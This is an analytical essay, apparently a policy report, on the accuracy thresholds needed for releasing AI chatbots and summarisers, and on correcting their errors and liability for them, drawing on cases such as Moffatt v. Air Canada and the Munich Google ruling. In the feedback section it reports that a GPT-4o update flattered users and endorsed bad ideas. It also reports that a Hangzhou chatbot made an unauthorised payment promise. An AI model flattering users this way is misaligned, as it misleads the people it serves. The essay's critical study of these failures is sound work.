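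The evidence for links is better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. In the paper's own experiments, linking claims about data to the steps of the analysis had a similar effect on how accurate people thought the claims were. But a link helps only people who open it, and only if the page supports the answer. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the page often did not. Quoting the relevant sentence beside each claim would make checking easier, and several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this.

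### Whether a warning justifies a lower release threshold

An operator might argue that the tool can be less accurate because users have been told to check its answers. The break-even formula shows how much checking users would have to do for that to be true. In this table, L is 4, checkers catch 60% of errors, checking costs 0.2, and people would otherwise get no answer.

| Share of answers that users check | Release threshold |
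|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| 1% | 79.9% |
| 10% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 76.3% |
| All | 69.2% |

The accuracy threshold could fall by almost 11 percentage points if everybody checked the answers, but by less than one point at the checking rates in the browsing records. Only the extra checking that the warning causes can justify lowering the threshold because of the warning. If the warning raised the share of answers checked from 10% to 15%, it would justify lowering the threshold by about 0.3 points. For errors with an L of 99, even universal checking would lower the threshold only from 99% to 98%.

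Lowering the threshold also shifts harm onto people who do not check. If half of users check and the tool is right 76.3% of the time, those who check gain about 0.18 per answer and the others lose the same amount. The people who lose may include those who trust the GOV.UK name most or find official guidance hardest to read.

A warning can also do harm if it makes people ignore answers instead of checking them. When L is 4, an answer from a tool that is 90% accurate is worth 0.5 on average, so someone who ignores its answers without checking them is worse off.

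A general warning that AI can make mistakes is therefore a poor reason to release a less accurate tool. The warning is still worth including because it is honest and easy to add, but the operator should set the accuracy threshold as if it had no effect until a test shows otherwise. The test would give participants realistic tasks in which some of the answers are wrong, show the warning to half the participants, and count how many in each group end up believing something false. It would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in that share from 80% to 70%.

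## Correcting errors after release

Warnings do little to make users check a tool's answers, so many of the errors that remain at release will mislead somebody. Supporters of early release rely on the operator's ability to correct these errors afterwards. Whether they are right to do so depends on how many errors the developers hear about, how long the fixes last, and how many people act on wrong answers in the meantime.

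### From a wrong answer to a lasting fix

A lasting correction takes six steps, and each of them can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the error | The answer looks right |
| They report it | They find no way to report it, or just look elsewhere |
| The developers find the cause | They ask the same question and get a right answer |
| They fix it | The fix covers only one wording of the question |
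| They test the fix | The chatbot happens to answer correctly that time |
| They keep the error from returning | A new model or another outdated page brings it back |

Most errors are probably never reported. Suppose users notice an obvious error 20% of the time and report 5% of the errors they notice. Each person who sees the error then has a 1% chance of reporting it. If 1,000 people get the same wrong answer, the developers are almost certain to hear about it. But if only one person in 1,000 would notice the error, the chance of any report falls to about 5%. Errors that affect few people also tend to go unreported. If an obvious error reaches only 20 people, because their circumstances are unusual, the chance of a report is 18%.

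The Open Data Institute expects the harm from wrong answers about government services to be "likely invisible". Errors in news and finance can also be hard to notice. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes stock prices off by a few dollars and market dates off by a day. In one answer, Gemini put the rise in health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Someone who had not seen the real figure would have no reason to report the error.

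Relying on reports changes the mix of errors. Suppose 10% of answers contain an obvious error that causes 1 unit of harm, and another 10% contain a hidden error that causes 9 units. If reports lead the developers to fix four fifths of the obvious errors and none of the hidden ones, the error rate falls from 20% to 12%, but the average harm per answer falls only from 1.00 to 0.92 units.

An operator can find hidden errors by having reviewers check a random sample of real conversations against the official guidance. Helpline staff can also record each case in which a caller relied on a wrong answer, since people often learn of a mistake only when a bill or a refusal arrives months later.

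Even a perfect fix helps only the people who ask afterwards. A newspaper can print a correction where readers of the original article may see it, but a chatbot user who got a wrong answer last month usually won't be told. The operator could send a correction to everyone who received the answer, but only if it kept a record of what each person asked, which some users would not want for questions about debt or illness.

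### Whether corrections last

Full Fact's August 2026 analysis gives some evidence on how AI models answer after a correction is published. The charity questioned versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about false claims and fake or mislabelled images, before and after publishing its own fact checks. It lists errors on more than 20 subjects before publication but only six afterwards. Five of the six were repeats of errors a model had made before publication.

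| Subject | Models that were wrong before | Models still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2025 video of a march, presented as showing a march in 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
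| Fake image of a moon crater | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | None |

The sixth was a new error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Before publication, Grok had attributed an invented remark to him. Afterwards, it generated a claim that he was not the mayor.

The improvement is encouraging, but the fact checks may not explain all of it. Other outlets may have debunked the same images in the meantime. Chatbots also give different answers to the same question on different days, so some errors would have disappeared from a second test even if nothing had changed. In its later daily benchmark, Full Fact found that answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

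A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single retest after a fix can mislead a developer. A chatbot that gives the wrong answer one time in five will pass a single retest 80% of the time without any fix, but it will pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time. The developer should repeat the question on several days and in several wordings, then add it to a permanent set of tests to run before every later change. Those tests will show whether old errors have returned, but they can't measure the overall error rate because they include only questions the chatbot once got wrong.

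### Patching an answer, repairing a source and replacing the model

The quickest fix is a patch, which changes or blocks the answer to a particular question. Google did this when it removed health summaries for certain search phrases. A patch is most useful as an emergency measure while developers look for the cause.

If an outdated page causes an error, correcting or removing the page can fix every answer that relies on it. Britain's Department for Business and Trade is trying this. Giorgio Di Tunno and Neil Starr, who work there, explain that Google's AI Overview gave the wrong fee for setting up a charity because it used a neglected GOV.UK page that mentioned charities, even though the department's main page was up to date. Hardly anyone visited such pages before AI tools began to search them.

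The department looked for guidance pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150 and redirected them. It chose not to add banners marking them as out of date, because people in its research had skipped over such banners and AI tools might still have used the text. One commenter pointed out that the tools might find the old text in the National Archives' copies. The department is now testing a plan to review pages on regulations at least every six months.

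GOV.UK had about 700,000 pages in early 2024, so 150 is a small start. The audit covered only pages with almost no readers, so it would have missed an outdated page with 50 views a year. Such a page could still lead AI tools to give wrong answers and mislead people who read it directly.

The department has published one comparison of answers before and after a correction. Copilot's earlier answer was that a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher before its owner can let it. After the department published a page bringing the relevant rules together, the answer was that the requirement depends on various factors. The new answer is more accurate, though an owner would still need to know those factors. With only one comparison, the change could be ordinary variation between answers. The department is buying software to track how AI tools use its pages, which could provide better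 evidence.

Leary (2025), in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*, defends the department's approach, arguing that the department controls its own content but not the chatbots. The content designer Iain Broome replies that this much upkeep is a "nightmare" for small companies and charities with at most one content designer. Both points are reasonable, since a small charity can keep its opening hours correct but can't audit everything other people have written about it.

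Good sources can greatly improve answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports on a test in which models judged whether claims were true. From memory, they scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 out of 1, and a version that reasoned at length gained only 0.06. With access to a curated collection of fact checks, the average score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. This is close to a best case, because somebody had already checked the claims. For a new benefit or a breaking news story, the right page may not exist yet.

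Replacing the model can improve answers on every subject at once, but it can also introduce errors. After Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the linked pages supported fewer of the correct answers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had meanwhile made the chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to repeat more misinformation.

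Later results look better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard also wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

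These tests used different false claims, so part of the change may come from the news rather than the models. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the share of failed responses fell from 40% in June to 25% in July, but cautions that July also had fewer fast-moving stories, which gave fact-checkers time to catch up. To find out whether a new model is better, an operator should ask the old and new models the same questions on the same day.

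### When early release is worth it

A simple model shows what early release can gain. Suppose a tool has an error rate of 20% and the operator wants to get it below 10%. With feedback from the public, the developers reduce the error rate by a tenth each month. Without it, they reduce it by a twentieth. After n months the error rate is

with feedback: 20% × 0.9ⁿ

without feedback: 20% × 0.95ⁿ

The error rate drops below 10% after 7 months with feedback and after 14 months without it. Early release therefore halves the time the tool takes to reach that target. But if the tool answers a million questions a month, about 1.04 million of its 7 million answers in the first 7 months are wrong.

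Waiting also has a downside, because people will use another source for 14 months. If that source's errors do the same harm as the tool's, early release is better when the source's error rate is above the figure in this table.

| Period considered | Baseline error rate above which early release reduces errors |
|---|---|
| First 7 months | 14.9% |
| First 14 months | 11.0% |
| First 2 years | 8.6% |

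The figure falls as the period gets longer because releasing early leads to a better tool. By the end of month 14, the tool released early has an error rate of 4.6%, while the one that stayed private has a rate of 9.8% and is only just ready for release.

If people would otherwise get no answer, the case for early release depends on how much harm errors do. Over two years, early release gives 12.8 million more right answers and 1.2 million more wrong ones than waiting. It is worthwhile if L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is below about 10.6, so it would be justified at an L of 4 but not at 99.

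All of this assumes that users notice and report errors. If they can't see the errors, the tool will improve by only a twentieth each month even after release. Early release then produces 2.05 million wrong answers in 14 months and leaves the tool no better than waiting would have. It is worthwhile only if L is below about 5.8. If L is between 5.8 and 10.6, the decision depends on whether users will notice and report errors, which an operator can test before release by planting some.

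With L at 9, early release is worthwhile over two years, but the tool does more harm than good in the first 7 months. The people who ask questions in those months bear that harm, while later users benefit from the improvements. Most of the early users will not know that they are taking part in a test.

A small pilot avoids most of this harm. At 10,000 questions a month, the tool would give about 10,400 wrong answers in 7 months instead of 1.04 million. It would still make 2,000 errors in the first month, which is probably more than a small team can investigate. The operator could also run the tool on questions from its search box or helpline without showing anyone the answers. Reviewers would see the unexpected questions, and nobody would act on the mistakes. A full public release adds useful feedback mainly about errors too rare to appear in a pilot.

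### The *Washington Post*'s podcasts

*The Washington Post* released its AI podcast product, Your Personal Podcast, despite poor test results. It makes an audio briefing based on what each listener has read. Chappell (2025) explains in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* that one language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the result.

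Before release, the Post held three rounds of tests in which staff marked each script as publishable or not. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed, according to Tani. The testers had instructions to fail a script if in doubt, so the share with serious errors was probably lower. But the internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much and could introduce more risk. The product team still recommended release. It planned to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and to label the podcast as a work in progress.

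The Washington Post announced its AI-generated podcast on December 10, 2025. Within two days, its staff had found mispronounced names and invented or misattributed quotes, according to *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025). Some scripts presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors frustrating, and another editor wanted the Post to withdraw the tool immediately. The newsroom's union asked why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard" than journalists, who have to correct their mistakes.

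The Post's managers saw the errors as a normal part of development. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* quotes a spokesperson who said that products launch only if they succeed with customers in the beta stage. In Morrissey's *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, Vineet Khosla, the chief technology officer, had said more generally that technologists expect to experiment and do not regard a slight mistake as a disaster, whereas journalists aim for perfection because print is permanent. Tani thought that trying many products was a forward-looking strategy for a newspaper that had fallen behind its rivals, though he doubted that many people wanted the AI podcast.

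The managers' argument would be stronger if they had evidence that the errors would fall. If the share of failed scripts started at 68% and fell by a tenth each month, it would take 19 months to get below 10%. The Post's own reviewers doubted that small changes would produce much progress. Listeners were also in a poor position to help. The Post told them in the app to check what they heard against the original articles, but it designed the podcast partly for people on the move, who can't easily do that. A listener who hears an invented quote in a convincing voice has little reason to report it.

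A beta label would be a better defence if the tool's faults were harmless. Mispronounced names may do little damage, and listeners can notice many of them, but an invented quote can harm the person quoted, who never agreed to test the tool. The Post could have limited the beta to staff and volunteers until it had fixed the worst errors, and still learned which voices and formats people liked.

Despite the criticism, the Post was still experimenting with personalized AI podcasts in May 2026, according to MIT Learn's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026). It appears not to have published a later failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether iteration worked. Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026) reports that the newspaper had cut about a third of its staff that February. Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* says that the cuts "all but eliminated"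 the audio department and ended the main human-made podcast. The Post's editor blamed falling online traffic, among other things. Nothing suggests that the AI podcast caused the cuts, but they left fewer people with the experience to judge the podcast's output.

### How feedback can mislead

Users sometimes prefer a wrong answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

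The usual tests had not caught the problem. The update had done well in automated evaluations, and users who tried it in a limited comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. It later said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

User approval could also favour a less accurate chatbot on questions about benefits. Suppose that 80% of pensioners approve when a chatbot wrongly tells them they can keep a heating payment, but only 50% approve when it correctly tells them to give it back. A version that is right 90% of the time on these questions gets 53% approval, while a version that is right 60% of the time gets 62%. Developers who chose by approval would pick the second version, which makes four times as many errors.

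Users also rate answers before they have seen the consequences. A pensioner may give an answer a thumbs-up and learn it was wrong only when a demand for repayment arrives the next year. Feedback is more useful for choosing which answers to review than for deciding which are right. Reviewers can check the answers users disliked, and a random sample of those they liked, against the official guidance.

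### Checking asylum summaries in use

Errors can be especially hard to find when the person they harm never sees the tool's output. Britain's Home Office uses one AI tool to summarize asylum interviews and another to search its policy information about other countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, examines both tools using ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The campaign group, which wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, found that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarize their cases. Applicants would be well placed to notice that a summary leaves out an arrest or gets a date wrong, but they cannot report the error if they do not know the summary exists.

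The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from its pilot of the summary tool because they were too inaccurate or incomplete. Every asylum caseworker got access to the tool in April 2026, and spot checks since then have found a higher error rate than the pilot did. The pilot may therefore have underestimated the error rate in real cases, though differences in how strictly reviewers marked the summaries could also explain some of the gap. Any benefit measured on the remaining summaries also leaves out the harm the faulty ones would do in ordinary use, where nobody removes them first.

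Subject experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries that the tool produced between April and July. A small share can be enough to estimate an average error rate, because precision depends on the number of summaries checked. If the tool had produced 10,000 summaries, experts would have checked 30 and had only a 26% chance of seeing an error that affects one summary in a hundred. With 100,000 summaries and 300 checks, the chance would have been 95%.

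Checking 0.3% of summaries does almost nothing to protect individual applicants. If 9% of 10,000 summaries were faulty, the experts would see about three of the 900. The rest would reach caseworkers, who could catch an error only by comparing the summary with the interview transcript, which takes up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit of their accuracy in use, and publish the results. The case for an audit is strong, because a mistake can contribute to sending someone back to danger and the spot checks gave a worse result than the pilot. The case for suspension depends on how often the errors change a decision, which nobody outside the Home Office can currently tell. In the meantime, showing each applicant the summary and letting them correct it would reduce the risk. It would also give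 the Home Office reports of errors from the people who know the facts best.

### Staged release and withdrawal

In a staged release, the operator gives the tool to a small group first and expands access only if it passes a test at each stage. GOV.UK Chat went through pilots like this before launch. The test can differ between stages. For example, an operator might admit a larger group of volunteers after reviewing 300 answers without finding a severe error, and open the tool to everyone after reviewing 3,000 with the same result.

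The operator should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the tool. After release, it will be tempted to explain each error away because it will have publicity, regular users and managers' reputations to protect. A written plan can set the error rate that triggers withdrawal, name the person who decides, and specify what users will get instead, such as the previous version or a list of links.

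The trigger for suspending a tool has to allow for chance variation in the number of errors found. Suppose a tool normally has an error rate of 5% and reviewers check 200 random answers each week, finding 10 errors on average. If the operator suspends the tool whenever they find 17 or more, it will do so needlessly about one week in 40. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the reviewers have roughly an 80% chance of finding that many in the first week. Severe errors need a stricter rule, because the operator should not wait for 17 people to miss a legal deadline before acting. A single confirmed case should be enough to suspend answers on that subject until the developers know the cause.

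Apple's suspension of its AI news summaries is an example of withdrawing a tool without published criteria for doing so. In December 2024, the BBC complained about an iPhone summary of its news alerts that contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. More errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. Apple first promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. On January 16, 2025, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps.

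Suspending the whole category of news summaries was a better fix than a label or a patch. Each news alert reports something different, so correcting the summary about Mangione would not have prevented the one about darts. Apple also left summaries on for other kinds of apps, where a mistake would usually reach only one person and not carry a news publisher's name. Readers lost little, because they could still see the original alerts.

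The complaint succeeded partly because the BBC could see the error, had its own reputation at stake and could publicize the dispute. A pensioner who gets a wrong answer about a heating payment has none of these advantages, so a public service needs a trigger for suspension that does not depend on complaints. It also needs a test for restoring the tool. Apple restored news summaries as an option later in 2025, with a warning that summarizing could change a headline's meaning, but it does not appear to have published an error rate for the new version.

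## Who pays for the errors

The operator decides whether to release a tool, but users and other people bear most of the harm when it is wrong. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore accept a lower accuracy than the public would. If it bears a share s of L, the cost of a wrong answer, and people would otherwise get no answer, it breaks even at an accuracy of

sL / (1 + sL)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 9), and the operator bears a tenth of that harm (s = 0.1), the operator breaks even at 47% accuracy. Counting all the harm raises the threshold to 90%. Let one unit be the benefit of a right answer. It is then rational for the operator to release a tool that is right 70% of the time, since it gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.43 units per answer, even though each answer does an average of 2 units of net harm once everyone's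 losses are counted.

The same gap reduces spending on accuracy. In the earlier example of a service with a million questions and an L of 4, it was best to stop improving the tool at an error rate of 2%. An operator that bears a tenth of the harm would stop at 3.8%.

The formula assumes that the operator gets the whole benefit of every right answer. In practice it gets only part of it, such as advertising income or savings on a helpline. If that part is a share b, the operator's threshold becomes

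sL / (b + sL)

An operator that gets a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm has the same accuracy threshold as the public, 90%. The two thresholds differ only when the operator's share of the harm differs from its share of the benefit. Making an operator pay for more of the harm can therefore push its threshold too high, if its share of the harm then exceeds its share of the benefit.

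### Harm to people who never used the tool

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read via Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the company says the government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and a letter served with the complaint put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

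A calculation that covers only users would miss nearly all of that loss. To include it, the operator increases L by the average harm that a wrong answer does to outsiders. Suppose L is 4, and one wrong answer in 50 falsely accuses somebody, with a harm to that person of 500. The harm to outsiders then averages 10 per wrong answer, which raises L to 14 and the threshold from 80% to 93%.

Dissatisfied users can switch to another service, and the operator loses their business. A company falsely accused in an AI answer was never a customer, so it can't put pressure on the operator by leaving. It can complain and, if that fails, sue.

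### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

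Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the right information was available elsewhere on the site, but did not explain why customers should have to check one page against another. It had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

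The ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care and a failure to take reasonable care over accuracy. Air Canada's duty to Moffatt came from their commercial relationship, which a free search engine or a government website may not have with its users. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it never produced. A better-prepared company might have shown that it had tested its chatbot carefully, or that its terms limited its liability.

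Paying one passenger full damages also does little to close the gap between the two thresholds if most people never claim. Suppose one misled passenger in 50 brings a claim like Moffatt's. The airline then pays about $16 for every $651 of harm, so s is 2.5%, leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity. With L at 9, its threshold would be about 18%. The error may have earned the airline money at first, because without it Moffatt would not have paid the full fare to fly at such short notice.

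A rule of reasonable care also differs from strict liability, under which the operator pays for every harmful error. If courts accepted 75% accuracy as reasonable, an operator would have no legal reason to exceed it, even though a tool with an L of 9 does more harm than good at that accuracy. If they required 90%, the operator would have a reason to reach the public's threshold, but users would still bear the harm from the remaining errors. The tribunal did not say what accuracy would have been enough.

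### False statements in AI answers

A Munich court went further than the Canadian tribunal by holding Google responsible for a false AI Overview without asking whether Google had been careless. In January 2026, somebody searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the overview began with "yes" and tied the publisher to subscription traps, confusing it with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection. The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2, Google referred them to an online form, and a similar overview appeared on February 10.

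On May 28 the court granted the publisher and a related company most of the interim injunction they sought, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated the sources in its own words and added claims found in none of them. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

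An injunction makes it expensive to repeat the same claims, but it does not compensate the publisher for customers it has already lost. Google's average accuracy is not a defence against the injunction. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling was not final in June, when Google said it would appeal.

A Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews on June 1, in a trademark case. A perfume company objected that overviews listed its brands beside cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court saw the overviews as a way of displaying search results, not as Google's own statements. The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in *KI Flash* (2026) that the two rulings need not conflict, because the Berlin overviews largely repeated what the linked pages contained, while the Munich ones added false claims.

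The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over its former chatbot Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a judge refused in July to dismiss the case.

A court in Hangzhou, China, ruled for the developer of a chatbot that gave a user false information about a university campus. The chatbot then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited the user to sue, which the user did. According to Sixth Tone, the court treated the answer as a service and not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and harm. Song and Wang explain that the developer had met its duty of care by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and by warning users. Liang notes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that the chatbot's promise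 did not bind the developer.

| Case | Disputed answer | Latest known ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | Publisher tied to scams | Interim injunction, May 2026 | Google said it would appeal; no outcome found |
| Perfume company v. Google, Berlin | Brands listed beside imitations | Claim rejected, June 2026 | No appeal ruling found |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | Invented government lawsuit | Google asked too late to move the case to federal court, January 2026 | No decision found on the claim itself |
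| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Invented crimes | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 | No finding of liability |
| User v. developer, Hangzhou | False campus information | Claim dismissed, December 2025 or January 2026 | Final |

There are other such cases, and PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States over two years. None of the rulings in the table depended on an error rate. The courts considered whose statement the AI output was (Munich) and what the developer had done to prevent errors (Hangzhou). Under the Hangzhou approach, a developer that wants to avoid liability needs records of its testing and safeguards more than a particular accuracy score.

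### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find out which rules applied to them. In 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that following some of its advice would break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the answers: employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The chatbot also could not correctly state the minimum wage.

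A shop owner who followed the advice on cash would break city law, but the advice on tips and vouchers would mostly harm workers and tenants who had never used the chatbot. The city bore little of this harm. Its main risk was losing public trust, which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, recognized. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), he alluded to the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

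The city kept the chatbot running. Eric Adams, then the mayor, said officials were identifying the problems and would fix them. They improved some answers, appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer, and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. That warning contradicted the chatbot's purpose, since a business owner who asks whether a practice is allowed is asking for something very close to legal advice. The warning also didn't protect a tenant whose landlord relied on the chatbot anyway.

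The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after the first reports. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was explaining a $12 billion budget gap when he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving, putting its cost at about half a million dollars. Someone on his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reports and suggested cutting it to save money. By February 4 the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". The errors drew attention to the chatbot, but the city said it closed it partly because of its cost, so an equally inaccurate chatbot that cost almost nothing to run might have lasted longer.

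A 2025 law could give New Yorkers a better way to challenge such tools. It requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of the city's algorithms, take public complaints and set up a process for corrections. The office was due by June 2026. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July, although the budget included $1.4 million for six employees.

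### What accuracy duties require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It sets no numerical threshold, but providers must state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. An organization that buys such a system would then have a figure to compare with its own threshold, though the provider chooses the test.

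The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, examine asylum claims or help judges interpret the law. It usually does not cover a chatbot that only explains the rules to the public, a search engine's AI summaries or a newspaper's podcasts. The Act mainly requires these services to be open, for example by telling people that they are dealing with AI. The accuracy duty therefore does not apply to most services that answer the public's questions, even though someone can lose a benefit as easily by believing a chatbot's wrong answer and never applying as by being wrongly refused.

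The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers more services but fewer kinds of error. It requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Britain has kept the same principle. The principle sets no numerical threshold for accuracy either, and it protects only living people whom the data identifies. A false accusation against a named person could breach it, but an incomplete answer about heating payments contains no personal data unless it concerns a particular pensioner.

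The court decided the Munich case under Germany's civil code, which has protected reputations since long before AI. The GDPR did not apply because the publishers were companies. The court also found that the AI Act, so far as it was in force, added only the option of complaining to a regulator to whatever remedies already existed.

### Whether liability keeps useful tools from people

The main argument against strict liability is that operators will withdraw tools that do more good than harm. Suppose a legal chatbot is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer does 9 times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 9), and its users have nowhere else to go. The average answer is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 to the public. If the operator gets only a tenth of the benefit but has to pay for all the harm, it loses an average of 0.355 per answer. It would need 98.9% accuracy to break even, and until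 the chatbot reached that level, people who cannot afford a lawyer would get no answer.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) warns that if a higher court upholds the Munich ruling, Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a company whose whole product is a chatbot might have to leave the country. The article quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, the law firm Grünecker expects broad liability to encourage overly restrictive systems.

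China's courts have largely accepted this argument. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court made fault the general rule for harm caused by AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court wanted to avoid excessive liability while the industry is young. A provider may still have to pay if it learns that its service is damaging somebody's reputation and does not act promptly.

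The argument against liability is weaker for search engines than for legal help. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The court noted that without the overview, people could still find answers through the ordinary links. Instead of leaving the country, an operator can set a higher threshold for answers that accuse named people or companies, and withhold accusations it cannot support. Google's later overviews for the same search warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm, so a safer answer was possible.

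Holding an operator liable only after it receives a complaint is a reasonable compromise for false accusations, because the victim often finds out and the operator can then stop repeating the claim. The Munich court considered such a limit, but Google had already received two complaints. The limit works badly when an answer leaves out a condition, because users seldom notice the omission. For those errors, a duty to test the tool and review its answers would protect users better than a right to sue.

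Where people have no good alternative, a public fund could pay part of the compensation. In the example of the legal chatbot, the operator would pay a tenth of each misled user's loss and the fund would pay the rest. The operator would then bear the same share of the harm as it gets of the benefit, so its accuracy threshold would be 90%, the same as the public's. The chatbot would stay available, and everyone who proved a loss would recover all of it, though they would first have to notice that they had been misled. The fund would pay about 0.4 per answer, less than the 0.95 per answer that users gain from the right ones.
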